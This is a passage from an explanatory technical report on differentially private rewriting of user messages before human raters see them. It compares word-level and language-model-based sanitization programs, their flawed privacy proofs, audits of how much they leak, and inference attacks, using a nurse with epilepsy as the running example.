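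Some words that are close together reveal the same secret. Feyisetan and colleagues list "encrypted", "decryption" and "encrypt" among the replacements for "encryption". Similarly, "epilepsy" might become "epileptic" or "seizures". The guarantee is strongest between these words, but it doesn't help the nurse, because any of them gives the diagnosis away. Feyisetan and colleagues acknowledge that the output still releases information about the neighbourhood of the original word.

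The difference between other near pairs matters a great deal to the rater. "Night" and "day" occur in much the same sentences, as do "losing" and "keeping", so an embedding will probably put each pair close together. If the program turns "night" into "day", the change counts as small, but part of reply A now looks irrelevant because a day nurse has less need of advice about lost sleep.

The words that identify people may get the least protection, because a word with no close neighbours is more likely to come out unchanged. Xu and colleagues found that the 50 most isolated words in a dataset of tweets each appeared, on average, in only 0.1% of the tweets. For the 50 most isolated words in a dataset of text messages, the average was 0.4%. They point out that such rare words can link a text to a specific record. For example, the name of a small hospital might well stay unchanged even when "nurse"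 is replaced.

### Original words, unrelated words and little in between

The case for metric differential privacy depends on the program often choosing a similar word, which Asghar and colleagues found it almost never does. They ran the program on 5,000 random words, counting each word's 100 nearest neighbours as close and all other words as distant. At every privacy budget, the output was nearly always either the original word or a distant one. This held for three common embeddings, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText.

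They compare the problem to hiding which American state someone lives in. A program adds noise to the person's coordinates and reports the nearest state. For someone in Kansas, the noisy point easily lands in a neighbouring state. For someone in Hawaii, it usually lands in the Pacific, where the nearest state is still Hawaii. In a high-dimensional embedding, nearly every word is like Hawaii, because its nearest neighbour is far away and the next ones are, relative to that distance, only slightly farther.

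In their averages for 300-dimensional GloVe, the original word beats its nearest neighbour if the relevant part of the noise stays below 2.9. The nearest neighbour beats the second nearest only if that part stays below 0.28, and the 101st if it stays below 1.0. At ε = 10, where that part has a standard deviation of 1.7, the original beats its nearest neighbour about 95% of the time, but the nearest neighbour beats the second nearest only about 56% of the time and the 101st about 72%. Once the noise is strong enough to displace the original, each near word has only a modest advantage over each of the hundreds of thousands of far ones.

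An embedding with fewer dimensions would not help much. In a version of GloVe trained on Twitter, the threshold for beating the nearest neighbour is 1.1 in 25 dimensions and 2.7 in 200. But the noise is also smaller in 25 dimensions, so at ε = 10 the threshold is about 2.1 standard deviations of the noise there, compared with 1.9 in 200 dimensions.

The count over 5,000 random words is better evidence of what a rater would usually see than Feyisetan and colleagues' published examples, which cover only a few chosen words. Those examples look better than the count. "Hockey" becomes "lacrosse", "nhl" or "goaltender", though "spacecraft" once becomes "airbender".

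Asghar and colleagues also rewrote an invented medical note, using 100-dimensional GloVe and ε = 10. The note says that Maria Gonzalez, a patient at Riverside Clinic, was diagnosed with depression in March 2023, and gives an address in San Francisco. In the rewritten text, her name is "maria carvalho" and she was "diagnosed with evanston". When they asked ChatGPT to correct the grammar, it wrote that Maria "was diagnosed in Evanston", which replaced the illness with a place.

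The protection in the same example is incomplete, because the first name, the house number 789 and the words "prescribed medication" all remained. The corrected version mentions "cognitive therapy", which would lead many readers to suspect a mental illness. A rater judging two chatbot replies to this note would not see the diagnosis but could still guess the general type of illness.

### Changing the noise or the choice of words

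Xu and colleagues tried to make isolated words change more often by using the Mahalanobis metric to stretch the noise along the directions in which the embedding varies most. At ε = 10 with GloVe, the share of unchanged words fell from 65% to 25%. They found no significant loss of accuracy compared with the original noise in two classification tasks, detecting tweets about disasters and detecting spam.

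But a program that leaves fewer words unchanged does not necessarily choose more similar replacements. In 100 runs at ε = 10, the average word changed about 75 times and turned into about 66 different words, so almost every replacement was a new one. Asghar and colleagues think the problem they found probably persists here, since the program still ends by searching for the nearest word. The two guarantees also use different distance measures, so ε = 10 means something somewhat different in each.

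Asghar and colleagues' own repair adds a final step. After finding the nearest word to the noisy point, the program ranks that word's neighbours and outputs one at random, with probability falling exponentially by rank. This step is post-processing, so it doesn't change the privacy guarantee. They chose the rate of decline for each embedding by trial and error. With their setting for 300-dimensional GloVe and ε = 10, the program keeps the nearest word about a third of the time and otherwise picks a neighbour, nearly always among the first ten. If the earlier steps return "epilepsy" 65% of the time, the final output is "epilepsy" about 21% of the time and a close neighbour about 43%. The step doesn't improve the other third of outputs, because a neighbour of an unrelated word is usually unrelated too.

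SanText, introduced by Yue, Du and colleagues (2021) in *Differential Privacy for Text Analytics via Natural Text Sanitization*, replaces a word x with y with probability proportional to exp(−½·ε·d(x, y)), so it doesn't have to search for the nearest word. The factor of one half accounts for the normalizing sum of these weights, which also changes with x. Yue and colleagues report that SanText is about 60 times as fast as the earlier program and that its accuracy in classifying film reviews is 28% higher on average at the same ε.

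Asghar and colleagues found that SanText, too, almost never picks a close neighbour. To see why, consider a simplified vocabulary in which "epilepsy" has 100 neighbours at distance 7 and 400,000 other words all lie at distance 10.

| ε | Output is "epilepsy" | Output is one of the 100 near words | Output is one of the 400,000 far words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 0.5% | 94% |
| 2.5 | 40% | 0.6% | 59% |
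| 3 | 89% | 0.2% | 11% |

The near words never reach 1%. At small budgets the far words outnumber them too heavily, and a budget large enough to suppress the far words also suppresses the near ones. Suppressing the near words also undoes the promised protection between illnesses. At ε = 2.5, "epilepsy" comes out 40% of the time when it is the true word, but only about 0.006% of the time when the true word is a particular near illness with similar surroundings. A rater who had thought all 101 illnesses equally likely could, on seeing "epilepsy", be 98% sure it was the true word.

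A second version, SanText+, protects only some of the words. Yue and colleagues treat the least frequent words in a body of text as sensitive and the rest as non-sensitive. The program always draws a sensitive word's replacement from the sensitive list. It keeps a non-sensitive word with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with a word from the sensitive list. Any non-sensitive word in the output is therefore original. In the nurse's message, "night", "last week", "manager" and "losing" would probably count as common. A rater could read most of the story around the replaced words and work out that it concerned a new diagnosis.

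### Small sets of permitted replacements

*A Customized Text Sanitization Mechanism with Differential Privacy* (Chen, Mo and colleagues, 2022) describes CusText, a program that rules out distant replacements. It divides the vocabulary into sets of K words, 20 in the main experiments, and replaces each word only with a member of its own set. To build each set, it picks a word, groups it with its nearest neighbours and removes them all from the vocabulary before building the next. Within a set, the program is slightly more likely to choose words closer to the original. At ε = 3, it keeps the original word between 5% and 19% of the time, depending on how near the other 19 words are. Most outputs are therefore related words, as the company would want.

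Chen and colleagues apply the ε limit only between words that share a set. If "epilepsy" shares a set with 19 other neurological conditions, a rater who sees any of the 20 knows that the original was one of them. Strict LDP applies the limit to every pair of words, so under that definition ε would be infinite. Chen and colleagues used a vocabulary of 65,713 words, which makes about 3,300 sets of 20. The output reveals which set each original word came from, and the program hides only which word in that set it was.

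Chen and colleagues tested the programs by rewriting both the training and test data for three language tasks. On film reviews, where random guessing is right half the time, a classifier reached 90.5% accuracy on the original text. With ε between 1 and 3, it reached 70% to 72% on text from CusText, and about 50% on text from SanText and from Feyisetan and colleagues' program. On a medical task that asks how similar two sentences are, the correlation between predicted and correct scores was 0.76 for the original text, about 0.5 for CusText and at most 0.17 for the other two.

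The comparison favours CusText more than the equal budgets suggest. Chen and colleagues converted the other programs' metric guarantees into ordinary ones by multiplying each metric ε by the largest distance between any two words. At a converted ε of 3, SanText has to hide each word from every other word, while CusText has to hide it only from the other 19 in its set. Without the conversion, SanText reached 80% accuracy at a metric ε of 3, but it gave so little protection that one to four fresh rewritings were enough to identify each of four test words with 95% confidence.

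CusText's accuracy on film reviews also barely changed between ε = 1 and ε = 3. Most of its usefulness probably comes from the sets, which ε does not cover. For the nurse, the quality of the set containing "epilepsy" would matter more than the privacy budget. Words that the program groups late share a set with whatever words are left. Chen and colleagues found that "she" and "alice" were less well protected than "car" and "happy" because their sets contained poorly related words.

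### Grammar, length and word order

Mattern and colleagues object to word-by-word replacement as such. Part of their criticism is that a metric can make ε look small. They compare two pairs of sentences:

- "Today I feel great" and "I feel great today"
- the same two sentences with "and will get a coffee" added

The second pair reveals no more about the writers than the first, since the only difference in style is where "today" goes. But more of its words are misaligned, so its distance is probably larger, and the guarantee then allows more leakage at the same ε. They see metric privacy as a relaxation of the guarantee that doesn't change how the program works. Reporting the largest distance alongside ε, as Chen and colleagues in effect did, addresses the complaint about presentation but does not reduce the leakage.

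They also tested grammar, since a program that replaces each word separately can easily put a noun where a verb belongs. On 1,000 random words, Feyisetan and colleagues' program changed the word type in 17.3% of cases at ε = 8 and 7.8% at ε = 10. At those rates, about four of the nurse's 23 words would change type at ε = 8 and about two at ε = 10.

Arnold and colleagues found that as the privacy budget shrinks, the output turns almost entirely into nouns. To counter this, they take the 20 words nearest to the noisy point and pick the closest one with the same part of speech as the original. At ε = 10, up to 81.4% of words kept their part of speech. They report 45.1% for the earlier program, but describe that number in one place as the share of words that kept their part of speech and in another as the share that changed, so the baseline was either 45% or 55%. Accuracy on later language tasks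 improved by up to 4.66%.

Matching each replacement to the original word's part of speech improved the grammar but did not restore the meaning. In an example from Arnold and colleagues, a film review that begins "it's been done before but never so vividly" becomes "itself grand having make since but otherwise back fatally". The matching also weakens the guarantee, although they describe the level of privacy as equivalent. The program has to look at the original word again to find its part of speech, so the step is not post-processing. The metric limit still holds between two nouns, but not between a noun and a verb.

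Length and word order are harder to fix. The eleventh word of the nurse's rewritten message always replaces "epilepsy", so if "diagnosed with" survives just before it, a rater knows that the original word was an illness. *A Collocation-based Method for Addressing Challenges in Word-level Metric Differential Privacy* (2024) proposes treating groups of words that often occur together as single units. This lets the length vary a little, but the units stay in their original order, and the paper's main tests cover only the program of Feyisetan and colleagues. *A Comparative Analysis of Word-Level Metric Differential Privacy* (Meisenbacher, Nandakumar and colleagues, 2024) compares seven word-level algorithms, all of which add noise to the embeddings of individual words.

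Word order and sentence structure can be enough to identify a writer. Mattern and colleagues took reviews by the ten most prolific users of the film site IMDb and rewrote them with Feyisetan and colleagues' program. They trained one classifier to name the author and another to tell positive reviews from negative, and scored both on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the original reviews, the author classifier scored 0.98 and the sentiment classifier 0.71. At ε = 8 the scores were 0.79 and 0.37, so rewriting removed about a fifth of the author signal and about half of the sentiment signal.

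An author classifier trained only on original reviews scored just 0.20 on the rewritten ones, so the result depends on an attacker who trains on the program's output. A rater reading one message from a stranger can't do that, but a contractor could if they kept thousands of rewritten messages and had samples of a known person's writing to run through the same program.

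## Rewriting whole messages with language models

Replacing words one at a time usually spoils the grammar, and it keeps the length and order of the original, which helps an attacker. A language model can write a new sentence instead. Some programs compress the message into a list of numbers, add noise to the numbers and have the model turn them back into text. Others have the model paraphrase the message, choosing each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. Either design can satisfy strict local differential privacy, but several published programs did not provide the guarantee claimed for them.

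### Adding noise to a compressed message

*ADePT* (2021), by Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues at Amazon Alexa, uses an autoencoder. This is a pair of neural networks: an encoder that turns a text into a vector of n numbers, and a decoder that turns the vector back into text. The program rewrites a message in four steps:

1. It encodes the message as a vector.
2. If the vector is longer than a fixed limit C, it shrinks the vector to length C.
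3. It adds random noise from a Laplace distribution to each number.
4. It decodes the noisy vector into a new text.

The second step, clipping, limits how far apart the vectors of two messages can be. This maximum distance is called the sensitivity, and the noise must be proportional to it. Krishna and colleagues set the sensitivity to 2C, the diameter of a sphere of radius C, and stated that they had proved the program differentially private.

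Habernal (2021), in *When differential privacy meets NLP*, showed that Laplace noise scaled to the sphere's width, 2C, is too small to guarantee a privacy loss of at most ε. The width is the largest straight-line distance between two clipped vectors, but Laplace noise has to be scaled to the largest sum of the absolute differences in each number, which can be greater. For example, the vectors (2C/3, 2C/3) and (−2C/3, −2C/3) each have a length of about 0.94C, so clipping leaves them unchanged. They differ by 4C/3 in each number, or 8C/3 in total, so the privacy loss between them can reach 4ε/3.

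If the encoder produces n numbers, the true sensitivity is 2C√n. Habernal assumed that n is between 32 and 1,024, which would make the true sensitivity about 6 to 32 times the value in the proof. A stated ε of 1 could therefore actually be 32. The error is easy to fix by adding more noise or clipping differently, but Habernal expected either fix to make the rewritten text less useful.

ADePT also leaked information through its training, because Krishna and colleagues had trained the autoencoder, without noise, on the same texts it would later rewrite. In *DP-Rewrite*, Igamberdiev, Arnold and Habernal (2022) rebuilt ADePT with correct clipping and tested it on two collections of short requests, ATIS (questions about flights) and Snips (commands to a voice assistant). They then trained a classifier to sort the rewritten Snips commands into seven kinds, and measured its F1 score, which is 1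 for a perfect classifier. At ε = 1,000, the score was 0.94 if the autoencoder had been trained on Snips and 0.20 if it had been trained on ATIS. Even without noise, the ATIS version scored only 0.18.

The autoencoder mostly returned sentences it had memorised. After training on Snips, it turned "what flights leave from phoenix" into "start playing my disney spring", which is close to "start playing my disney playlist" in the Snips data. A company that trained such a model on user conversations could show a rater something close to another user's message. The stated ε would not cover this leak, because it applies only to the message that goes into the program.

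### DP-BART

Igamberdiev and Habernal avoided both problems in DP-BART. They started from BART, a language model pretrained on public text, and used only public text for any further training. Shrinking the whole vector destroyed what BART had learnt, so they clipped each number in it separately, to between −0.1 and 0.1.

BART's encoder produces a vector with 768 numbers per token, or 15,360 for a 20-token text. The largest straight-line distance between two clipped vectors of that length is 2 × 0.1 × √15,360, or about 24.8. Igamberdiev and Habernal got better results from Gaussian noise, whose scale depends on this distance and which requires an allowance δ. At ε = 500 and δ = 10^−5, their formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 0.9, nine times the largest value a clipped number can have.

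To reduce the noise, they always set the same 76% or so of the numbers to zero and retrained the model to work with the rest. This halves the noise at ε = 500, to about 0.44. Their best version also trains the model to decode noisy vectors. It can still recover something about the text because thousands of numbers carry overlapping information about it. At ε = 1, however, the noise in the reduced vector would have a standard deviation of about 45, which is 450 times the largest value any number in it can take.

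The noise has to be this large because any two texts are neighbours under the strict definition. Igamberdiev and Habernal suggest restricting neighbours to texts from one domain or dataset. For the nurse, that might mean hiding the message only among other messages about health at work. This would need much less noise, but the rater would learn the domain, and the strength of the protection would depend on how many texts the domain contained.

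### Choosing each token at random

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every token w in its vocabulary a score u(w), also called a logit, and the program converts the scores into probabilities. For an input x, the probability of choosing token v is

exp(u_x(v)/T) / Σ_w exp(u_x(w)/T)

The temperature T controls how much the scores affect which token the program picks. The program nearly always picks the highest-scoring token when T is low, but all tokens become almost equally likely when T is high.

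Mattern and colleagues pointed out that this is a case of the exponential mechanism, a general method for choosing privately from a list, in which an option's probability rises exponentially with its score. The method needs a limit on how much the input can change a score, which the program can ensure by clipping every score to a fixed range of width Δ (*Thinking Outside of the Differential Privacy Box*, 2024).

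The cost per token follows from comparing two messages, x and y. Suppose the program has written the same tokens so far for both. The probability of choosing v next for x, divided by the probability for y, is

exp((u_x(v) − u_y(v))/T) × [Σ_w exp(u_y(w)/T) / Σ_w exp(u_x(w)/T)]

The two scores for v differ by at most Δ, so the first factor is at most e^(Δ/T). In the second factor, each term of the upper sum is at most e^(Δ/T) times the matching term of the lower sum, so the ratio of the sums is also at most e^(Δ/T). The product is at most e^(2Δ/T), which means that each token costs

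ε = 2Δ/T

and a rewritten text of n tokens costs 2nΔ/T. Here n is the length of the output, so the program has to fix the number of tokens in advance or set a maximum.

If Δ = 20 and T = 1, each token adds 40 to ε, so 100 tokens bring it to 4,000. The formula somewhat overstates the privacy loss. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the exact worst case is about 30.8 per token, or 3,080 for 100 tokens, but neither total gives a useful privacy guarantee.

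The company can lower the total by raising the temperature. The table shows how this affects the text when Δ = 20. The last column assumes the most favourable case, in which the model gives one token the highest possible score and the other 49,999 the lowest.

| Temperature | ε per token | ε for 100 tokens | Chance of choosing the model's favourite token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4,000 | 99.99% |
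| 1.85 | 21.6 | 2,160 | 50% |
| 4 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 40 | 1 | 100 | 0.003% |
| 400 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.002% |

At a total of 10, the highest-scoring token is only 5% more likely than any other, so the rater sees 100 tokens drawn almost evenly from the vocabulary. Even at a total of 1,000, the text is incoherent. A better model can't prevent this, because the right token's score can't go above the top of the range, however confident the model is.

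*ER-AE* (2019) proposed a version of the exponential mechanism that first divides the options into two sets, because the standard mechanism needs a large budget to choose from a whole vocabulary. The new version's guarantee is ε + ln s, where s is the number of options. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, ln s alone is 10.8, so generating 100 tokens would need a total budget of at least 1,080.

### The paraphrasing programs

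Mattern and colleagues' own program, which later papers call DP-Paraphrase, uses GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They trained it to paraphrase using sentence pairs where all five human annotators agreed that one sentence followed from the other. Unlike word-by-word programs, it can change a text's length and word order.

Their results do not fit their privacy guarantee. The proof assumes that the model's word scores lie between 0 and 1. They tested settings labelled from ε = 10 down to 0.05, where the label is 1/T and T is the sampling temperature. The output was about equally fluent at every setting and, as measured by perplexity, more fluent than the original film reviews. But the label 0.05 corresponds to a temperature of 20, which should produce almost random words if the scores lie between 0 and 1. The program they tested therefore probably did not sample in the way the proof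 requires.

*Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting* (Utpala, Hooker and Chen, 2023) introduced DP-Prompt, which removed the need for special training. DP-Prompt gives an existing model the document followed by an instruction such as "Paraphrase of the document:" and samples the answer at a chosen temperature. This suits a company that already runs a capable chatbot.

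When ChatGPT paraphrased reviews at a temperature of 1.5, a classifier judged their sentiment as well as it did for the originals. The paraphrases were also readable. One paraphrase of a restaurant review kept the $8 cocktail, the $3.25 club soda and the poor phone reception. But at a temperature of 2, ChatGPT paraphrased another review as saying that an oil change "was nowhere caplow and overall tidy professionalism".

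Utpala and colleagues could not clip ChatGPT's scores for these results because ChatGPT did not expose them. They argue that the privacy guarantee still holds because scores are always finite in practice, but nobody can calculate ε without a known range. They also warn that a paraphrase may conceal someone's style and still reveal explicit personal details. In the nurse's case, a good paraphrase would probably keep the job, city and illness.

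Two common practices also invalidate the guarantee. The first is sampling only from the 40 or so highest-scoring tokens, which many systems do to improve the text. Any token outside that list has zero probability, so some outputs become possible for one message and impossible for another. The second is training the rewriting model on the private documents, since the proof holds only if the model was not trained on them. A company that trains its chatbot on user conversations would therefore need a separate model to rewrite them.

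*DP-MLM* (Meisenbacher, Chevli and colleagues, 2024) rewrites messages with a masked language model, which learns to fill a gap from the words on both sides. The program masks one token at a time, gives the model the original sentence alongside the partly rewritten one, and samples a replacement. In the paper's example, "The cat sat on the mat" becomes "The kitten slept on the pillow". Including the original sentence keeps the replacements relevant, and clipping the model's scores limits how much they can reveal about it.

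DP-MLM's software leaves common function words unchanged by default. In the nurse's message, "I", "my" and "with" would probably stay in place, and the privacy budget does not cover them. DP-MLM also replaces tokens one for one, so its output keeps the original length and order, as with the word-by-word programs. A separate method, DP-ST, extracts semantic triples from a document, which are short statements such as "nurse, has, epilepsy". It privately swaps them for other triples and has a large language model write a new text from those.

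Newer work uses the same arithmetic. *Mask-Free Privacy Extraction and Rewriting* (2026) still clips the scores, sets the temperature to 2Δ/ε and gives its guarantee per token. *DP-GTR* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) has a model write several paraphrases and uses the most fluent one to guide a final version. Choosing by fluency doesn't use the original message, so it is post-processing and adds nothing to the privacy budget. But every paraphrase counts towards the budget, and ten at ε = 4,000 each add up to ε = 40,000.

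### Why the stated budgets are hard to compare

A budget per token must be multiplied by the length of the text before it can be compared with a budget for a document, but other differences remain. DP-BART's Gaussian version also has an allowance δ, which sampling from clipped scores does not need. A sampling program's budget grows with the length of its output, while DP-BART's budget stays fixed and its noise grows with length.

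Even two per-token values of ε for the same program may not be comparable. *Just Rewrite It Again* (Meisenbacher and Matthes, 2024) ran DP-Prompt with Flan-T5-large, a public model from Google, and clipped its scores to between −95 and 8. That range is 103 wide, so at a temperature of 1.5, ε is 137 per token. *With Privacy, Size Matters* (Meisenbacher and Matthes, 2025) used the same model, clipping range and temperature but reported an ε of 1.33 per token, because it rescaled the clipped scores to between 0 and 1 before calculating ε.

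| Program and setting | ε as reported | Unit | ε for 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-BART | 500 | document | 500 |
| DP-MLM | 50 | token | 5,000 |
| DP-Prompt, 2024 calculation | 137 | token | 13,700 |
| DP-Prompt, 2025 calculation | 1.33 | token | 133 |

Rescaling is valid if the program then samples from the rescaled scores. But at a temperature of 1.5, the best token would then be less than twice as likely as the worst, so the output would be nearly random. In the 2025 tests, a classifier sorted news articles rewritten at this setting into four topics with 92.5% accuracy, which would not be possible if the text were nearly random. For those articles, the true privacy loss is probably closer to 137 per token.

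Two programs with equal totals could still offer different protection in practice, because one may come much closer to its limit than the other. A 2026 audit therefore tested such programs by attacking them.

### How much a classifier can learn from the rewritten text

Researchers usually test whether rewritten texts are still useful by training a classifier on them. Igamberdiev and Habernal did this with the training texts of five datasets and tested the classifiers on original texts. On Snips, training on the original texts gives an F1 score of 0.98, while training on rewrites from the best version of DP-BART gave 0.65 at ε = 500. Scores with the corrected ADePT stayed below 0.15.

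On about two million Amazon reviews, where the classifier only had to tell positive from negative, the best version scored 0.82 at ε = 250 and 0.33, no better than guessing, at ε = 100. The dataset closest to the nurse's message contained more than 160,000 drug reviews in which patients describe their conditions and treatments. Every program scored poorly on it at every privacy budget. DP-BART's tests also kept only the first 20 tokens of each text, which would cut off the nurse's worry about losing shifts.

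Meisenbacher and colleagues tested DP-MLM on a standard set of language tasks, using rewritten text for both training and testing. The results depended strongly on how much detail each task requires.

| ε per token | Sentiment of film reviews | Similarity in meaning of two sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 95.7 | 84.6 |
| 10 | 68.5 | 6.1 |
| 50 | 84.1 | 26.2 |
| 250 | 86.1 | 60.8 |

The scores are out of 100. At 50 per token, most of the sentiment score survives, but less than a third of the score for comparing meanings does. A rater's choice between reply A, about epilepsy and night work, and reply B, which offers general encouragement, is more like comparing meanings than judging sentiment.

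More training data only partly makes up for the accuracy lost to rewriting. In the 2025 study, Meisenbacher and Matthes rewrote four large collections of text with three programs, trained classifiers on 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each, and tested them on rewritten texts. On news articles rewritten by the basic version of DP-BART at ε = 500, accuracy rose from 53.0% with a tenth of the data to 57.7% with all 120,000 articles. On the original articles, it rose from 92.3% to 94.5%, so ten times as much data narrowed the gap from 39 percentage points to 37.

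At ε = 1,500, DP-BART reached 87.6% on the full set and 87.1% on a tenth of it. Meisenbacher and Matthes then added a fifth collection, of about a million tweets. Classifiers trained on tweets rewritten by DP-Prompt stayed near 50% at every size, about as well as always answering "positive" would have done, since about half of the tweets were positive. Adding more rewritten tweets did not restore the signal that the rewriting had destroyed. The researchers conclude that larger collections generally improve the balance between privacy and usefulness, though how much depends on the program and the task.

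### Rewriting the text again

Post-processing leaves the guarantee intact, so the company could have another model repair the rewritten text. In the 2024 study, Meisenbacher and Matthes rewrote 100,000 public web texts with DP-BART or DP-Prompt, then trained Flan-T5-large to turn each rewritten text back into its original. They used the trained model to rewrite restaurant and business reviews a second time. In a more elaborate version, they trained the model further on public reviews of the same kind.

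They scored how close each rewritten review was in meaning to the original, with identical texts scoring 1. Yelp reviews rewritten by DP-BART at ε = 625 scored 0.31. A second rewrite, meant to repair the text, left the score at 0.31 in its basic version and raised it to 0.42 in its elaborate version. At ε = 1,875, the repair lowered the score from 0.57 to 0.50 with the basic version and 0.53 with the elaborate one. In most of their tests, the repair also made it harder for a classifier to identify the author or the author's gender.

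The repair model never sees the original, so it can't recover information that the noise removed. It fills the gaps with what is usual in its training texts. If the noise removed the illness from the nurse's message, the model might supply "migraine", and the rater would read a fluent question that the user never asked. Meisenbacher and Matthes list loss of factual accuracy as a risk but did not measure it. A fluent mistake may be worse than obvious nonsense, which the rater can at least decline to judge.

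### Many noisy texts and one noisy text

A classifier can learn from many texts even if a person could infer almost nothing from any one of them. Suppose that after rewriting, the word "useless" appears in 10% of negative reviews and 9% of positive ones. In 100,000 reviews of each kind, the word appears in about 10,000 negative reviews and 9,000 positive ones. Chance would typically change that difference by only about 130, so the pattern is clear to a classifier trained on all the reviews. A person who sees the word in one review, and has no other evidence, can be only 53% sure that the review is negative.

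Every training text also comes with the correct answer, because the star rating or topic is taken from the original. Igamberdiev and Habernal then test the classifier on original texts, where it can apply what it has learnt to clean sentences. The DP-MLM and dataset-size tests are closer to the rater's position, because the classifier has to label rewritten texts one at a time. But it has already been trained on thousands of rewritten texts with their correct labels, so it has learnt which traces of the original tend to survive.

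A rater gets no such training and has to supply the label that the classifier is given. The rater also has to judge something more specific than whether a review is positive. To prefer reply A for the right reason, the rater has to see from one text that the user has epilepsy and works nights. If that text instead describes a teacher with a broken arm, the rater can't use the thousands of other rewritten messages to correct the error, and the company records whatever preference the rater gives. A classifier's high accuracy therefore doesn't show that a person would choose the same reply. Testing that requires comparing human labels on original and rewritten text.

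## What a rater can recover from rewritten text

The privacy budget sets an upper limit on what a rewritten message can leak, and what an attack recovers sets a lower limit. At the budgets of hundreds or thousands that keep text readable, the upper limit allows a rater to be nearly certain of the original message, so the evidence for privacy depends on how little the known attacks recover.

The attacker here is a rater, who may be curious or assisted. A curious rater reads the text on the screen and draws conclusions from it without tools or any knowledge of the user. An assisted rater pastes the text into a language model or already knows something about the user, as a rater with a cousin on the nurse's ward might. The same ε limits what both can learn, but when ε is large the assisted rater may learn far more. The studies below all used programs as attackers, so they are better evidence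 about the assisted rater.

### An audit of six rewriting programs

Li and colleagues compared six programs with a method they call TeDA, short for Text Distinguishability Audit. Each round of the audit has three steps:

1. The researchers pick a text at random from a dataset, and a second text that is as different from it as possible.
2. They choose one of the two at random and run the rewriting program on it.
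3. The attacker sees the rewritten text and both candidates, and guesses which one was the source.

Each program and setting was tested for 10,000 rounds. In the main test, the attacker was Qwen3-8B, a small public language model. In another, the attacker turned each text into an embedding and picked the candidate whose embedding was closer to that of the rewritten text.

If a program satisfies ε-LDP, the attacker can be right at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time. Li and colleagues use this in reverse to estimate ε from the success rate p:

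estimated ε = ln(p/(1 − p))

Random guessing is right half the time, which gives an estimate of zero. To allow for luck, the researchers use the lower end of a confidence interval for p. Even 10,000 correct guesses in a row show only that the true rate is above roughly 99.95%, so the estimate cannot exceed about 7.54, though a program that reaches this ceiling may leak much more.

The four datasets contain questions about flights (ATIS), commands to a voice assistant (Snips), film reviews (SST-2) and reviews of businesses (Trustpilot). DP-ST, which replaces short statements with others, ran only on Trustpilot because it could not reliably extract such statements from the other texts. The stated budgets went up to 2,500.

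ADePT and DP-BART, which add noise to a vector for the whole text, had leakage close to zero on every dataset. DP-MLM and DP-Prompt, which choose one token at a time, leaked substantially more, and their leakage rose with the privacy budget. DP-ST's leakage was between that of these two groups. DP-Paraphrase also works token by token, but it leaked less than DP-Prompt, and its leakage barely changed with the budget.

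Part of the gap comes from comparing per-token budgets with whole-text budgets. But when Li and colleagues converted the per-token budgets to sentence totals on the flight questions, the order of the programs stayed the same. It also stayed broadly the same with the embedding attack, with up to 16 candidates, and with candidates that resembled each other.

To illustrate these scores, the table gives fragments of each program's rewrite of a Trustpilot review that begins "I've only used it once and it helped!"

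| Program | ε = 10 | ε = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ADePT | "more growing app" | "sues run barcelona because now provided" |
| DP-BART | (nothing) | "Click here to view the latest edition of" |
| DP-Paraphrase | "used one person" | "I dysphagia. I classroom." |
| DP-Prompt | "70 contacts too People distinguish" | "I've only used it once and it helped!" |
| DP-MLM | "only surprised it once and it ant!" | "only considered it once and it acted!" |
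| DP-ST | "I am being used by Asos." | "I have used it." |

DP-Prompt copied the review at ε = 1,000, and at ε = 250 it copied another review word for word, including the company's name. In both cases, a rater would have read almost exactly what the user wrote, even though the program nominally provides differential privacy.

A low estimate does not rule out serious leaks, because the audit averages over many texts while ε covers the worst case. Suppose a program shows one message in 100 unchanged, which exposes that user completely, and replaces the others with random words. The attacker would be right 50.5% of the time, and after the allowance for luck, the estimated ε would probably be zero.

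### Low leakage from ruined text

ADePT and DP-BART had almost no measured leakage because they keep hardly any of the message. Li and colleagues also trained classifiers on the rewritten texts and tested them on originals. Rewriting with ADePT or DP-BART substantially reduced the classifiers' accuracy. The token-level programs preserved more of it, but they also made it easier for a classifier to infer the writer's gender.

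Leakage and usefulness are even more closely linked for a rater. The attacker in the audit only has to tell which of two very different texts was the source, and a rater needs to know at least that much to judge the replies. A rater who can't tell whether a rewritten text began as a question about epilepsy or a request for a recipe can't judge whether reply A answers it. A good program would therefore show high leakage when the two candidates are unrelated and low leakage when they differ only in a private detail, such as epilepsy versus diabetes. The audit does not show that any of the six programs does this.

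DP-BART's results also show that the loss may have little to do with the noise. Its measured leakage fell when the budget rose from 1,000 to 2,500, although a larger budget means less noise. When Li and colleagues attacked the noisy vector directly, before DP-BART turned it back into text, they could identify the source almost every time at the largest budgets. The vector still contained the information, but the decoder could not use it. The researchers think that clipping had distorted the vector so much that the decoder produced memorised phrases instead. At ε = 2,500, DP-BART rewrote reviews of two different products as "The following is a rush transcript."

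A rater sees only the text, so the decoder's failure protects the user, though only by accident. If a company improved the decoder to give raters better text, that text would probably also leak more, with no change in the stated ε. The protection also depends on the company keeping the noisy vectors away from raters.

DP-Paraphrase seems to lose the message for another reason. Its underlying model learned to paraphrase from short descriptive sentences, and it tends to write more of them whatever the input. For a command that began with "listen", the model gave a 71.6% probability to starting the paraphrase with "The" and at most 0.23% to starting it with "listen". A budget of 2,500 per token cannot help when the model assigns so little probability to the user's words.

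### Guessing the original words

Word-by-word programs leave more for an attacker to work with. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization*, worked out the best possible way to guess an original word from its replacement. By Bayes' rule, an attacker who sees the word y should choose the word x that maximises

Pr(y | x) · Pr(x)

The first factor is how often the program turns x into y. The second is how often people write x.

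Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rater sees "narcolepsy" and the user could only have written "narcolepsy" or "epilepsy". The program prints "narcolepsy" 15% of the time when the user wrote "narcolepsy" and 6% of the time when the user wrote "epilepsy". If people write about epilepsy ten times as often as narcolepsy, the odds are 10 × 6 to 15, or four to one, that the user wrote "epilepsy". The attacker's best guess is therefore "epilepsy", even though that word does not appear in the text.

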